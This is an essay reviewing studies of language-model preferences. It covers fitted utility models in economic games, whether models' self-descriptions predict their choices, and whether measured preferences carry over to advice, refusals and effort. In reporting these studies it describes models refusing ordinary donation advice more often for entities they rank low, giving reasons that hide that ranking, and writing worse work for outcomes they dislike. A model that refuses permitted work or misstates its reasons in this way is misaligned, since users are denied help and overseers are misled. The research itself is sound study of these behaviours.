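The full model predicted held-out choices significantly better than both models that combined the instructed preferences with fitted mistakes, on every measure and in all three games. It also generally beat the perfect-obedience model. The results section reports that it outperformed the model with fitted preferences and no mistakes on all measures, though the conclusion reports this for "most" measures.

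The two models without mistakes are easy to beat on log loss. They have a precision of 10,000, so if a system with a purely selfish profile gives up a tenth of a token by choosing the second-best action, that choice alone adds about 100 to the total log loss, compared with 2.4 for guessing at random among the 11 actions. The model with instructed preferences and all kinds of mistakes is much harder to beat. Since the full model beats it, the systems seem to depart from their instructions in ways that recur in new scenarios and that the modeled mistakes don't fully explain.

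The significance tests resampled both scenarios and systems, which is a sound design, but three systems are too few to support broad conclusions about language models.

The systems departed from their instructions mostly in how they balanced goals. Across profiles, the fitted weights correlated with the instructed ones at 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game and 0.87 in the common-pool dilemma. Average altruism was 0.05 under selfish instructions and 0.93 under selfless ones, but the systems distinguished degrees less well. Instructed weights on money of one third and one half produced average weights of 0.47 and 0.48 in the games. Systems told to care only about the environment had a fitted environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma but only 0.42 in the common-pool dilemma. A persona account that names the character's priorities would therefore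 predict the broad pattern, but one that predicts exact trade-offs would often be wrong.

### From questionnaires to games

Abels and colleagues also gave the systems 15 elicitation instruments, ten established in economics and psychology and five of their own. In these, the system divided tokens between itself and a passive recipient, or chose between keeping tokens and giving them to an environmental cause. The researchers fitted the same utility function to the answers, but attributed mistakes only to limited precision and lapses because there were no later rounds to plan for.

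The two sources gave very different weights for the systems without a profile. In the elicitation tasks, all three systems valued the other person's money about as much as their own, which corresponds to an altruism of about 0.5, but in every game their altruism was close to zero. Environmental weights were also high in elicitation and much lower in the games, falling to almost nothing in the common-pool dilemma. In the example above, where the threshold is 0.3, a system that gave weight only to money would contribute if its altruism were 0.5 but not if it were near zero.

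Games require foresight that questionnaires don't, so poor planning could explain the gap. To test this, Abels and colleagues looked only at final rounds, where there is no future to plan for. For every system and every game, models fitted to the system's elicitation answers still predicted lower earnings than it obtained. The difference was largest for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they kept much more for themselves than their answers implied.

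The partner may be part of the explanation. The game prompt disclosed the rule that the partner followed, and a system may care less about the earnings of something that behaves like a program than about those of a passive recipient. If so, the system was still altruistic in the games, but its altruism covered fewer kinds of recipient. Telling the system that a person receives the scripted partner's earnings would test this.

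The weights on money and the environment fitted in one game were generally closer to those fitted in another than the elicited weights were. Abels and colleagues then used all the parameters fitted in one game, including those for mistakes, to predict choices in another without refitting. These predictions were usually at least as accurate as assuming perfect obedience to the instructions. They were slightly less accurate only for Qwen in the common-pool dilemma and for Muse when parameters from that game were used in the public goods game. The collective-risk dilemma was consistently the best source of parameters. Abels and colleagues suggest that this is because it shares a personal cost of contributing with one of the other games and a threshold for disaster with the other.

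The transferred models had lower log loss in every comparison, but Abels and colleagues acknowledge that this is mostly because the perfect-obedience model makes extremely confident predictions. The gains in accuracy are better evidence, because making every prediction less confident wouldn't produce them. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the success comes from the transferred preferences. A stricter test would add a model that keeps the instructed preferences and transfers only the parameters for mistakes. If the fully transferred model beat that one too, it would show that the preferences themselves had carried over.

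The games also share a prompt style, a set of outcomes and scripted partners, so moving from one game to another is a smaller step than moving from questionnaires to games. Hung similarly found that instruments agreed when their tasks were alike.

### Separating preferences from errors

A model that includes both preferences and mistakes can often explain the same behaviour in more than one way. A system that contributes little may not care about its partner, may fail to look ahead, or may choose carelessly. If the model fits the data about equally well under each explanation, its estimate of altruism means little, even if its predictions are accurate.

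In the public goods example, when each token returns 0.7 to both players, the log odds of contributing one more token in the last round are β(a − 0.3)/10, ignoring lapses and repetition. An altruism (a) of 0.5 with a precision (β) of 10 gives log odds of 0.2, and so does an altruism of 0.4 with a precision of 20. No number of repeats of this scenario could distinguish these two pairs of values.

A different scenario can distinguish the two systems. If a token returns 0.9 to the contributor and 0.7 to the partner, the log odds become β(0.8a − 0.1)/10. The more altruistic but less precise system now has log odds of 0.30, and the other has 0.44. Varying the scenario can also distinguish foresight from altruism. Suppose the partner copies the system's previous contribution. A selfish system that plans ahead will contribute early, because giving up 0.3 tokens now earns 0.7 in the next round, but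 it will stop in the last round. A selfish system that ignores the future will never contribute, and a sufficiently altruistic system will contribute to the end.

Abels and colleagues address the problem by varying the scenarios in this way and estimating all the parameters together. Their method is Bayesian, so it produces a range of parameter combinations weighted by how well they fit and how plausible they were beforehand. If high altruism with low precision fits about as well as lower altruism with higher precision, both stay in the range, and the estimate of altruism becomes less certain. Fixing the precision before estimating altruism would hide that uncertainty. The ten repeats of some scenarios also help by showing how much the system's choices vary when nothing else changes.

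This answer is good but incomplete, and Abels and colleagues say that joint estimation does not guarantee a unique separation. Their starting assumptions favour far-sighted and precise decisions, so the method tends to attribute ambiguous choices to preferences. The utility function may also omit something the system responds to, such as a sense of what a good participant is supposed to do, and its effect would then be attributed to other weights. Each game and profile was worded in only one way, so the estimates may partly reflect that wording.

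However, the near-zero altruism in the public goods game is hard to attribute to mistakes. A system that chose at random would contribute half its tokens on average, which would help its partner and lower its own earnings, so careless choices would have made Muse and Qwen look more generous than they were. In the final round, both earned nearly as much as they could and left their partners with little.

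Telling the system the partner's rule removed another source of ambiguity, because the system did not have to guess what the partner would do. With a human partner or another AI system, a low contribution could also come from the system expecting little from its partner. A researcher would then need to measure that expectation too, for example by asking the system in a separate conversation to predict the partner's move.

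## Whether a system's own description of its values predicts its choices

A researcher can also ask a system what it values and test the answer, such as "I value honesty and enjoy creative work", by the same standard as other accounts of the system's choices. An accurate self-description would be very useful because it would predict choices that nobody has thought to test. However, a system trained on enough writing about AI can produce a plausible description of an AI assistant whether or not that description fits its own choices.

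### A fair test

The system has to describe its values first, in a separate conversation, so that it can't base the description on the test choices. Someone else, such as human readers or a different AI system, then has to read the description and estimate, for each pair of tasks, the probability that the tested system would choose the first. If the tested system made these estimates itself, its own preferences would influence them, and even an empty description would seem to predict its choices.

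The same readers also make predictions from other texts of about the same length, and the researcher compares the log losses.

| Comparison text | What it means if the self-description predicts better |
|---|---|
| A placebo about an unrelated subject | The self-description contains something relevant to the choices |
| A generic description of an AI assistant | It contains something specific to this system |
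| A description that an observer wrote from the system's other choices | The system could report something that the observer missed |

The last comparison depends on how many choices the observer saw, because a description based on ten choices is easier to beat than one based on a thousand.

### Ten systems in each other's prompts

*The Quine Test* comes closest to this design. A quine is a computer program that prints its own code, and the researchers asked whether a model's self-description could similarly reproduce its choices in another system. Ten models, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, each described their values, preferences, personality and way of deciding in versions of roughly 100, 500 and 2,000 words. For one set of descriptions, the researchers told each model that another AI system would have to behave exactly like it, and for the other set they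 didn't mention a purpose.

The researchers then put each description in another system's prompt and asked that system which of two options it preferred. One of the 110 questions was a choice between a rounded figure for a headline and the exact figure with its decimals. They asked every question twice with the options in each order.

The researchers scored how closely the choices matched the author's. A score of 1 means identical choice rates on every question, and 0 means firm opposite answers on every one. With only the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", two different systems scored 0.892 on average, equivalent to giving firm opposite answers to 12 of the 110 questions and identical answers to the rest. A fresh copy of the same system scored 0.979, equivalent to about two firm opposite answers.

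A good description should therefore have raised the score from 0.892 towards 0.979. The table shows the average change for different texts. Its descriptions are those written without a stated purpose, and each pair consists of an author and a different system that read the text.

| Text in the prompt | Pairs | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-description, 100 words | 20 | −0.014 |
| Self-description, 500 words | 20 | −0.018 |
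| Self-description, 2,000 words | 20 | −0.013 |
| Unrelated prose, 500 words | 20 | −0.010 |
| Self-description, 500 words | 6 | −0.004 |
| The same description, reworded by another system | 6 | −0.007 |
| The same description, with an instruction to answer as the system it describes | 6 | −0.013 |
| Description that the author wrote from its choices on other questions | 6 | −0.031 |
| List of 50–57 of the author's choices on other questions | 6 | −0.008 |
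| List of the author's answers to the test questions | 6 | +0.097 |

The self-descriptions did no better than unrelated prose. Neither telling the author about the purpose nor rewording the text helped. At 500 words, 10 of the 20 pairs moved clearly further apart and only one moved clearly closer. The list of answers worked well, so systems can follow information in their prompts. But that list contains the solutions to the test, so its success doesn't show whether a summary of someone's values can predict new choices.

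The researchers tested all the other texts on questions they had not used to prepare them. The paper uses "held-out" differently, for 90 questions that the researchers rejected because the systems' answers depended too much on the order of the options. They used these questions only to prepare texts, not to calculate the scores in the table. Descriptions that other systems wrote from choices on the rejected questions lowered the score by 0.124, but this was a poor test of observers because a third of DeepSeek V3's results on those questions were ties.

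Using stable questions instead reduced the damage. When systems read descriptions of themselves based on these questions, it made almost no difference whether the system or an observer had written the description (0.852 and 0.846). The researchers therefore found no sign that the systems knew more about themselves than an observer with the same information did.

The list of the author's real choices on other questions didn't improve the score either, which may help explain part of the failure. The systems may have been bad at generalizing from examples. Or the author's choices on one half of the questions may have had little bearing on its choices on the other half, in which case even a perfect summary of its values would have predicted little. Fitting a choice model to one half and testing it on the other would help show which explanation is right.

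Another important difference from the fair test is that the systems that read the descriptions mostly answered for themselves, so their own preferences mixed with the author's. A reader who only had to forecast the author's choices might have learned more from the descriptions. However, telling systems to answer as the author would, which is the closest instruction to forecasting, didn't help.

A better method could also have extracted little from the descriptions. They changed the readers' choices, but the changes had a cosine of only 0.20 with those needed to match the author (1 would mean exactly the right direction). Even if rescaled to the best size, the changes would remove only about 4% (0.2²) of the squared distance between reader and author. Unrelated prose produced some of the same changes.

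### Descriptions of an assigned character

Another part of the experiment shows that systems can act on at least some descriptions of values. The researchers gave three of the systems written policies of about 150 words. One policy favoured caution, human oversight and tradition, another favoured autonomy and discovery, and the third favoured whatever produced the most total welfare. While following a policy, each system wrote a description of itself, which the other systems then read.

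These descriptions raised the score by 0.185, almost as much as the policies themselves did (0.198). The same systems' ordinary self-descriptions lowered it by 0.010 on the same questions. The comparison is not entirely even, because the policies had moved these systems' choices far from the other systems' defaults, which left more room for the score to improve. These systems could also restate the policy in their prompt, but they had no such text for their ordinary preferences.

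The failure of ordinary self-descriptions suggests that a researcher testing the account based on an assistant character shouldn't rely on the system's own description of that character to predict what it would choose. The failure doesn't refute the account, because training could have produced such a character without giving the system the ability to describe it.

### Naming the attribute that decided a choice

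In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked systems for something more specific than a general description of their values. They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without reasoning. Some problems offered a choice between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Others were about public policies or software. Every choice involved a trade-off, because each option was better than the other on at least one attribute.

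Freedman and Toni inferred each system's priorities by fitting a logit model to its choices on 400 problems. An attribute's contribution to a choice is its weight multiplied by the difference between the options on that attribute. Suppose safety has a weight of 1.2 and efficacy 0.9. If drug A is one level safer and two levels more effective than drug B, safety contributes 1.2 and efficacy 1.8. Efficacy is then the main reason to choose A, although safety has the larger weight.

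On 100 new problems, the fitted models predicted 80.4% of the systems' choices. Each system also named the most important attribute in the same reply as its choice, and this matched the attribute with the largest contribution in the fitted model 61.0% of the time. When the systems scored how decisive each attribute was in a separate conversation, the highest-scoring attribute matched the one with the largest contribution 61.3% of the time.

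The 61.0% figure is hard to interpret on its own. When the model predicts the wrong choice, its main attribute supports the option that the system rejected, so a sensible answer can't match it. Excluding these cases raises the agreement to about 76% (61.0/80.4). But guesswork would also match fairly often. If all combinations of levels were equally likely, each option would be better on exactly one attribute in 24% of the problems, and any sensible answer would then match. A system that always picked the option that was better on more attributes, then named at random one of the attributes that favored it, would match about 59% of the time. The systems' answers therefore seem to contain some information about their priorities, but much less than the raw agreement suggests.

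Freedman and Toni also checked which attribute had more effect in 314 cases where the fitted model's attribute differed from the one the system had named. Deleting the model's attribute from the problem changed the system's choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the system had named. Some choices would have changed by chance, but the difference is good evidence that the fitted model identified the more influential attribute.

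Neither kind of self-report fairly tests whether a system's description of its values predicts its choices. A system that names an attribute after choosing may be justifying the choice, and one that scores the attributes is shown the same two options again. Freedman and Toni turned the scores into predicted choices, which agreed with the fitted model's predictions 76.7% of the time. That figure can't be compared with the 80.4%, which measures agreement with the systems' actual choices.

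### Stated costs and medical decisions

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared the costs implied by AI systems' medical decisions with the costs the systems reported. The systems read about patients and could diagnose a condition, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate conversation, they estimated the probability that the patient had the condition. The researchers then used a logit model to find the costs of a false alarm, a missed case and a deferral that best explained the decisions, given those probabilities.

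For example, suppose the probability of illness is 20%, and the fitted losses are 1 for a false alarm, 5 for a missed case and 0.5 for deferring. The expected loss is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for diagnosing the illness, 0.2 × 5 = 1 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so the model predicts a deferral. If the system's stated losses are instead 1 for a false alarm, 10 for a missed case and 1 for deferring, they predict a diagnosis.

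Yamin and colleagues asked for the costs both in general and for particular patients. The table shows how many decisions each set of costs predicted correctly.

| System | Stated in general | Stated for the patient | Fitted to decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
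| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

Yamin and colleagues seem to have scored the fitted costs on the same decisions they used to fit them, which gives those costs an advantage. But they fitted only three costs, so this advantage can hardly explain a gap of more than 50 percentage points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Llama is an exception, since the costs it stated for particular patients predicted its decisions almost as well as the fitted ones.

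A high percentage wouldn't necessarily show self-knowledge, because some systems deferred almost every decision under some conditions, and any set of costs with a low enough cost for deferring will predict that. Comparing a system's stated costs with a generic set, or with another system's, would show whether they contain anything specific to that system.

It is also unclear which decisions the stated costs should match. When Yamin and colleagues added a probability of illness to the prompt, the systems deferred less, and the fitted cost of deferring rose relative to the cost of a false alarm. One statement of costs therefore can't accurately describe the decisions made both with and without that probability.

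### General principles and particular cases

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han compared AI models' answers to 23 general questions with their choices in concrete scenarios. They reworded each general question ten times and changed one factor at a time in the scenarios. GPT-4.1 said that sacrificing one life to save five was acceptable, and it chose to make a self-driving car swerve into one person to spare five. But when swerving would hit two people, it kept the car on course, although that would hit more people.

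The researchers measured how often each system favoured a principle in general and how often it did so in the scenarios. The two rates differed by an average of 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, on a scale from 0 to 1. Chance explains some of this difference. If a system favoured a principle half the time in both settings and gave ten answers in each, the two rates would still differ by about 0.18 on average.

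Some of the general questions also aren't about the system's own values. One is whether people care more about looks than money when choosing a partner, and in its scenarios the system has to choose a partner as a man called Peter or a woman called Kate. A system could be right about people in general and still choose differently as Kate.

Gu and colleagues excluded Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the comparison. It gave neutral answers to the general questions 84% of the time on average, so they couldn't identify the principles it favoured, although it did choose in the concrete scenarios. The results therefore cover only systems that stated clear preferences on the general questions. Another option would be to treat a neutral answer as a prediction that the system will choose each side half the time. If Claude's choices then leaned heavily to one side, its self-description would score poorly on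 log loss.

### When a high match is empty

Asking a system which option it would choose and then offering it the same options may amount to asking the same question twice. This could explain why Hung found a correlation of 0.99 between systems' predictions and their choices. For example, a system that always answers "A" will predict its choices correctly, which takes no knowledge of its values.

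A match can also come from similarities that existed before anyone wrote a description. In *The Quine Test*, systems scored 0.979 against their earlier choices with no description, 0.954 after reading about ocean currents, 0.926 after reading another system's description, and 0.918 after reading their own 500-word descriptions. Their own descriptions had moved them away from their usual choices, and most of the match came from their being the same systems.

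To avoid an uninformative match between a system's description of its values and its choices, a researcher can ask for the description without showing the system the options, then check whether an outsider predicts the choices equally well. *The Quine Test* cites a strict standard for introspection from Song and colleagues, who require a system's access to itself to be more reliable than what a third party could infer with the same resources.

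### When a low match is misleading

A system that knows its own values can still show a low match between its description and its choices, because those values may be too abstract to determine the choice. Valuing honesty gives a system a reason to prefer the exact figure to the rounded one, but it doesn't settle whether a nation should help its own poor first or send aid wherever the need is greatest. The values a system acts on may also change with the setting, as Abels and colleagues found when they compared questionnaires with games.

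Noise in either measure also lowers the correlation between self-ratings and choices. By the attenuation formula, self-ratings with a reliability of 0.7 and choices with a reliability of 0.5 would correlate at only about 0.59, even if they would correlate perfectly without noise.

A study of people's stated priorities shows how much the result can depend on measurement. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed data from 1,396 people who had rated the importance of seven qualities in AI responses, such as factuality, safety and creativity. The participants then wrote prompts and rated responses from up to four AI systems at a time. If they knew their own priorities, those who put factuality first should have rewarded factual responses more than others did.

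Chen and colleagues first measured the qualities from the text, for example by counting numbers and names as a sign of informative content. On average, a one-standard-deviation increase in a quality's stated importance added 0.09 points to its effect on the ratings, which was indistinguishable from zero. When they instead measured each quality by how strongly other participants had perceived it in responses from the same AI system, the figure rose to 0.93 points, a clear effect. The stated priorities were the same in both analyses, so anyone who had used only the text measures might have concluded that people don't know what they value. Chen and colleagues caution that the second measure may also do better because it averages over many people.

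Response length had the strongest association with ratings of any measured feature, although the survey never asked about it. More concrete statements were better at predicting how people responded to length. People who had asked for shorter responses in earlier conversations rewarded length less, but their relative priorities among the seven qualities didn't predict how much they rewarded it.

Noise was also a serious problem. Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations into two random halves and used each half to estimate how much that person cared about each feature. The two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.021 on average. Chen and colleagues also found evidence of stable differences between people, especially in how much length mattered. In simulations with stable differences of that size, the correlations were still below 0.05, because most people had only about six conversations.

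People's stated priorities didn't detectably improve predictions of their held-out ratings either. A model that ignored individual differences put 65.8% of response pairs in the right order. Adding the comments people had made in their other conversations raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model without any personal information raised it by 1.11 points. Self-descriptions can therefore fail to improve predictions for people as well as AI systems, although rating responses is too different from choosing tasks to compare the numbers directly.

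When a system's description of its values doesn't match its choices well, the possible reasons are easier to tell apart than they are in people, because a system can answer thousands of questions. A researcher can ask the system to describe its values many times to measure how reliable the description is, and can ask about concrete features such as length and tedium as well as abstract values. If reliable statements about concrete features still don't predict reliable choices made in the same setting, the most likely explanation is that the system lacks self-knowledge.

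## Whether measured preferences predict behaviour outside the choice test

In most of the tests so far, a system chooses from a fixed set of options. Even when Abels and colleagues applied parameters fitted in one game to another, the system was still choosing a number from 0 to 10. An account can predict all such choices without predicting any other behaviour, because a system may be able to compare two options without either of them affecting what it does next.

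A Bradley–Terry model predicts whether the system picks the poem, but it contains nothing about how good the poem will be. Predicting quality takes a second formula, such as

ln(odds that work done for outcome A beats work done for outcome B) = k(u_A − u_B)

where k measures how strongly the value of an outcome affects the quality of the work. Answers to "A or B?" contain no information about k. Two systems could answer every such question identically, while one works harder for the outcomes it ranks highly and the other, with a k of zero, doesn't. Predicting answers and predicting effort are therefore separate claims, and each needs its own test.

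Researchers have tried several kinds of behaviour, listed here roughly by their distance from the original question.

| Behaviour | What changes from "A or B?" |
|---|---|
| Choosing a topic | The system has to spend time on what it picks |
| Giving advice | The system picks on behalf of a user |
| Refusing | The system declines to pick at all |
| Working harder | Nobody offers a choice, and only the quality of the work can vary |
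| Predicting a user's words | The system isn't speaking for itself |

### Choosing which letters to read

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) compared what three Anthropic systems said they liked with what they did in a virtual environment. They first asked each system what it would like to talk about, using three wordings and 100 calls for each. When asked for a top choice, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 mostly named consciousness and understanding, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to name AI and creativity.

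The environment had four rooms, each with 20 letters for the system to read and answer. The letters in one room were about topics the system had said it preferred. Those in the other three contained coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism of the system. Every session began with a tour that showed the system what each room contained. The themes changed rooms between sessions.

In one condition the system explored freely. In the other two, entering a room cost or earned coins once the system had read four letters. When entry cost coins, the price was 20 for the favourite room, 2 for the room of criticism and 10 for the others. When entry earned coins, the system received 2 for the favourite room, 20 for the room of criticism and 10 for the others. The table shows the average share of letters that each system read from its favourite room, over ten sessions per condition. Reading at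 random would give 25%.

| System | Free exploration | Favourite room costs most | Favourite room pays least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

Without coins, stated interests matched behaviour for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 but not for Sonnet 3.7. The match counts against the account based on question format, because moving between rooms is little like answering a question about favourite topics. It fits both a stable ranking and a character with philosophical tastes, but it doesn't show that the systems liked their own topics in particular, since the other rooms offered only coding, chores and insults. Filling the favourite room with another system's topics would test whether they did.

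The results with coins are harder to interpret. Tagliabue and Dung conclude that Opus 4 still preferred its stated topics when criticism paid ten times as much. But over the ten sessions it read 36 letters on those topics and 33 critical ones, and in five of the sessions it read more critical letters than letters on its stated topics. These totals include the four letters it read in each session before the rewards began.

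The costs required little sacrifice. The coins had no stated use, one entry fee covered any number of letters, and most sessions ended with more than 100 of the 200 starting coins unspent. Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that they don't know how the systems viewed the coins, and that charging for entry instead of for reading letters may have been a design flaw.

Sonnet 3.7 did respond to the rewards, collecting an average of 1,150 coins per session, largely by going in and out of the room of criticism. Something in the environment could therefore attract it, even though it spread its reading evenly in the free condition. Its stated interests had varied more with the wording of the question, so the "favourite" room may not have held its favourites.

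Agreement on topics also doesn't make a system's other self-reports reliable. In a separate experiment, Tagliabue and Dung gave the systems a wellbeing questionnaire scored from 42 to 294. Telling Opus 4 to put its replies in a code block raised its average score from 178 to 204.

### Advising a user where to donate

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested advice, refusals and task performance in five unnamed leading systems from two companies. They chose 72 entities that a user might donate to, then measured each system's preferences by having it compare every pair of entities and, separately, rank 36 of them in a single list. The rankings from the two methods correlated at 0.91 or 0.92 in every system.

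In separate conversations, a user who had won $1,000 in a lottery asked which of two entities should get the money. The advice correlated with the measured preferences at 0.94–0.98. When a user asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 entities, the correlations were 0.80–0.91.

These correlations are very high partly because the questions were so similar. The "preference" question was which entity has the most positive impact on the world, and a user deciding where to donate wants to know much the same thing. The donation advice is therefore a weak test of whether a preference affects other behaviour. It still matters in practice, because the system's ranking could influence where the money goes.

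The result does little to distinguish the accounts, because a system's advice would match its earlier answers whether it had absorbed the entities' reputations from human writing, learned them in later training or formed its own ranking. Neither position bias nor a wish to please this particular user can easily explain the match, since the researchers varied the order of the options and the user gave no hint of a favourite.

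### Refusing to answer

The systems often refused to give donation advice, so for most tests Slama and colleagues used prompts that made refusals less likely. To study refusals, they removed those prompts and counted how many times they had to repeat a question, up to 100, before the system named one of the two entities. All five systems needed more attempts for entities they ranked lower, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

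Those correlations describe totals for each entity, and individual questions were harder to predict. The measured preferences for the two entities explained 5% to 31% of the variation in the number of attempts, depending on the system.

The reasons systems gave for refusing also varied with the entity's rank. Three systems called the donation a personal decision in 96–99% of their refusals about the highest-ranked quarter of entities, but in only 51–61% of those about the lowest-ranked quarter, where they cited neutrality more often. A user who received a single refusal could not tell that the system's ranking predicted it.

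The refusals support the harmlessness-training account at least as much as the stable-ranking account. Training may teach a system to avoid endorsing controversial entities and to rate their impact as low. To separate the accounts, a researcher could have people rate how controversial each entity is, then check whether the system's ranking still improves predictions in a model that also includes those ratings.

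### Answering correctly for a preferred cause

In the next test, Slama and colleagues kept the user's request the same and changed only who would benefit. The user asked for help with a true-or-false question and promised to donate a $1,000 prize to a named entity if the answer was right. The main analysis used 9,427 questions from BoolQ, a reading comprehension test.

Two systems were more accurate when a higher-ranked entity stood to gain, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64 across the 72 entities. Two others showed no significant relationship. The remaining system, Model D, showed the reverse, with a correlation of −0.24. That missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance, but the correlation on a second set of 3,270 questions was −0.29, which met the threshold.

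The correlation was 0.64, but Model C's accuracy rose only from 88.9% for its least preferred entities to 89.5% for its most preferred ones. The correlation can be high despite such a small difference because each entity's accuracy is an average over thousands of questions, which removes most of the noise. An entity's rank barely helps predict whether the system will answer a particular question correctly.

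The refusal results were also mixed. Model C refused more often when the prize would go to an entity it ranked low, sometimes on the grounds that helping would be cheating. Model D refused more often when the prize would go to one it ranked high, although it had refused donation advice more often for entities it ranked low. A consistent tendency to help higher-ranked entities more willingly can't explain both models' results.

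Slama and colleagues then gave the systems longer tasks in which they could use software tools and search the web. They used 53 tasks from GAIA, a test for AI assistants, and 16 hacking challenges from Cybench. They compared each system's five highest-ranked entities with its five lowest-ranked, with five attempts per task and entity, and found no significant difference in any system.

As Slama and colleagues say, this test could have missed small effects. If a system solves half the tasks and the attempts are independent, the margin of error on the difference is about 4 percentage points on GAIA and 7 on Cybench. An effect the size of Model C's on BoolQ would be far too small to detect.

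### Writing better for a preferred outcome

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tests effort more directly. Zhou and Ackerman fitted 28 rankings across seven systems, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, and four areas: religions, animal species, countries and political policies. All 28 were accurate on held-out pairs. Outcomes in the first three areas were numbers of lives saved, such as 60 giant pandas or 1,000 people of a particular religion.

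The systems then entered competitions in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the system won. The tasks were writing essays, grant proposal abstracts, and technical incident reports, and translating from Chinese. For each comparison, a system did the same task twice, once for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and once for one in the bottom third. Three AI judges compared the two pieces in both orders, without information about the outcomes, and could declare a tie.

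The comparisons covered seven systems, four tasks and four areas, with 75 for each combination, or 8,400 judged pairs in total. The first row of the table shows how often the work for the preferred outcome won, excluding ties. The other rows come from similar comparisons in which something else changed.

| Comparison | All tasks | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
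| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% |
| Instruction to try hard against no instruction | 76.8% | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% |

The overall rate for preferred outcomes has a 95% confidence interval of 48.7–53.6%, which includes 50%. Preferred outcomes produced no reliable improvement in any of the 28 combinations of system and task, while the instruction to try hard produced a reliable improvement in 25 of them.

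Leaving out ties makes a small effect look larger than it would be in practice. The judges agreed on a winner in only 3,865 of the 8,400 pairs, or 46%. Even at the top of the confidence interval, the preferred outcome would win about 25 pairs in every 100, lose about 21 and tie in the rest.

Grant abstracts were about five words longer for preferred outcomes. This was the closest result to an effect, but it was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many features of the text. The instruction to try hard lengthened the abstracts by about 14 words and the incident reports by about 66.

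### Reading a null result

A result like 51.2% could mean that the preferences don't affect effort, or that the test is too insensitive to detect an effect. The systems might already be writing as well as they can, or the judges might be unable to tell better work from worse. Researchers rule out these explanations with a *positive control*, a change that should produce an effect if the test can detect one.

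The instruction to try hard is a good positive control for the writing tasks, because it used the same kinds of prompt and the same judging procedure. Its success shows that the systems had room to improve and that the judges could detect improvement. The control was weakest for translations, where it worked in four of the seven systems, so that null result is the least informative of the four null results.

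Some tests fail this check. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the systems solved 57.7% of problems when offered a preferred outcome, 59.5% when offered a low-ranked one and 57.3% with no incentive. But according to Ackerman, a strongly worded appeal to do their best didn't raise their scores either. Since the direct appeal had no effect, it isn't surprising that the indirect incentive failed too.

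The BoolQ, GAIA and Cybench results have the same problem. Slama and colleagues included a prompt in which the user needed the money to support a family, but none that told the systems to try harder. Without that control, it's hard to say whether the systems that showed no significant effect were indifferent to the entities or were already doing their best for every entity.

An instruction to try hard can't show whether a system responds to what the sponsor will fund, since the instruction doesn't mention the sponsor. The harmful outcomes are a better control because they appeared in the sentence about the sponsor. The systems wrote worse when winning would fund those outcomes, even with outright refusals excluded, so the systems responded to at least some outcomes.

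No outcome in the sponsor's sentence, however good, made the systems write better, so the test still lacks a control showing that this kind of incentive can improve writing. It also lacks a human comparison. People who enter an essay competition may try equally hard whichever charity benefits, in which case we would conclude from the same test that they don't care about charities.

### Whether the stakes were large enough and believable

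Zhou and Ackerman found no reliable trend in the effect as the difference in utility between the two outcomes grew. The effect should grow with that difference if, as one objection holds, the outcomes weren't valuable enough to matter. The odds that the preferred outcome would win rose by 3% for each additional unit of difference, with a confidence interval from a 7% fall to a 14% rise. In the earlier formula, k is therefore about 0.03, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.13.

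The 10% of pairs with the largest utility gaps did have the highest win rate, 57.3%. Ackerman attributes this to political policies, where the systems seem to have written worse for policies they ranked very low rather than better for those they ranked high. This resembles the result for harmful outcomes and suggests that strong dislike may affect the quality of work even if liking doesn't.

The preferred outcomes also failed to beat the ordinary prompt from the effort experiment, in which the sponsor would fund care at a children's hospital, winning 48.6% of comparisons. An instruction to try hard easily beat the same prompt, so the systems could have done better. Letting the systems reason before writing their essays didn't produce an effect either.

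A reader raised another objection in an online discussion of the results, suggesting that the systems could probably tell the scenario was fake. Ackerman replied that the harmful outcomes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did change the systems' work. He added that the systems rarely expressed suspicion in their written reasoning and much more often took the scenario at face value, according to two AI systems that reviewed the reasoning.

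The first part of the reply is weaker than it looks, because a system trained to avoid helping with bioweapons may write worse whenever a prompt mentions them, whether or not it believes that a sponsor exists. The second part is more relevant, but the main experiment ran with reasoning off, so there was no written reasoning to inspect. Researchers would avoid the problem by offering a system something they can deliver, such as a choice of its next task.

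The overall pattern favours the accounts based on training and on an assistant character. A system trained to be helpful and harmless should write equally well for any acceptable outcome, write better when told to, and write worse when success would cause harm. A system playing a character should write better when the prompt calls the character world-class. The results are evidence against the view that the ranking describes goals the system works towards, but not against the view that it describes stable judgements.

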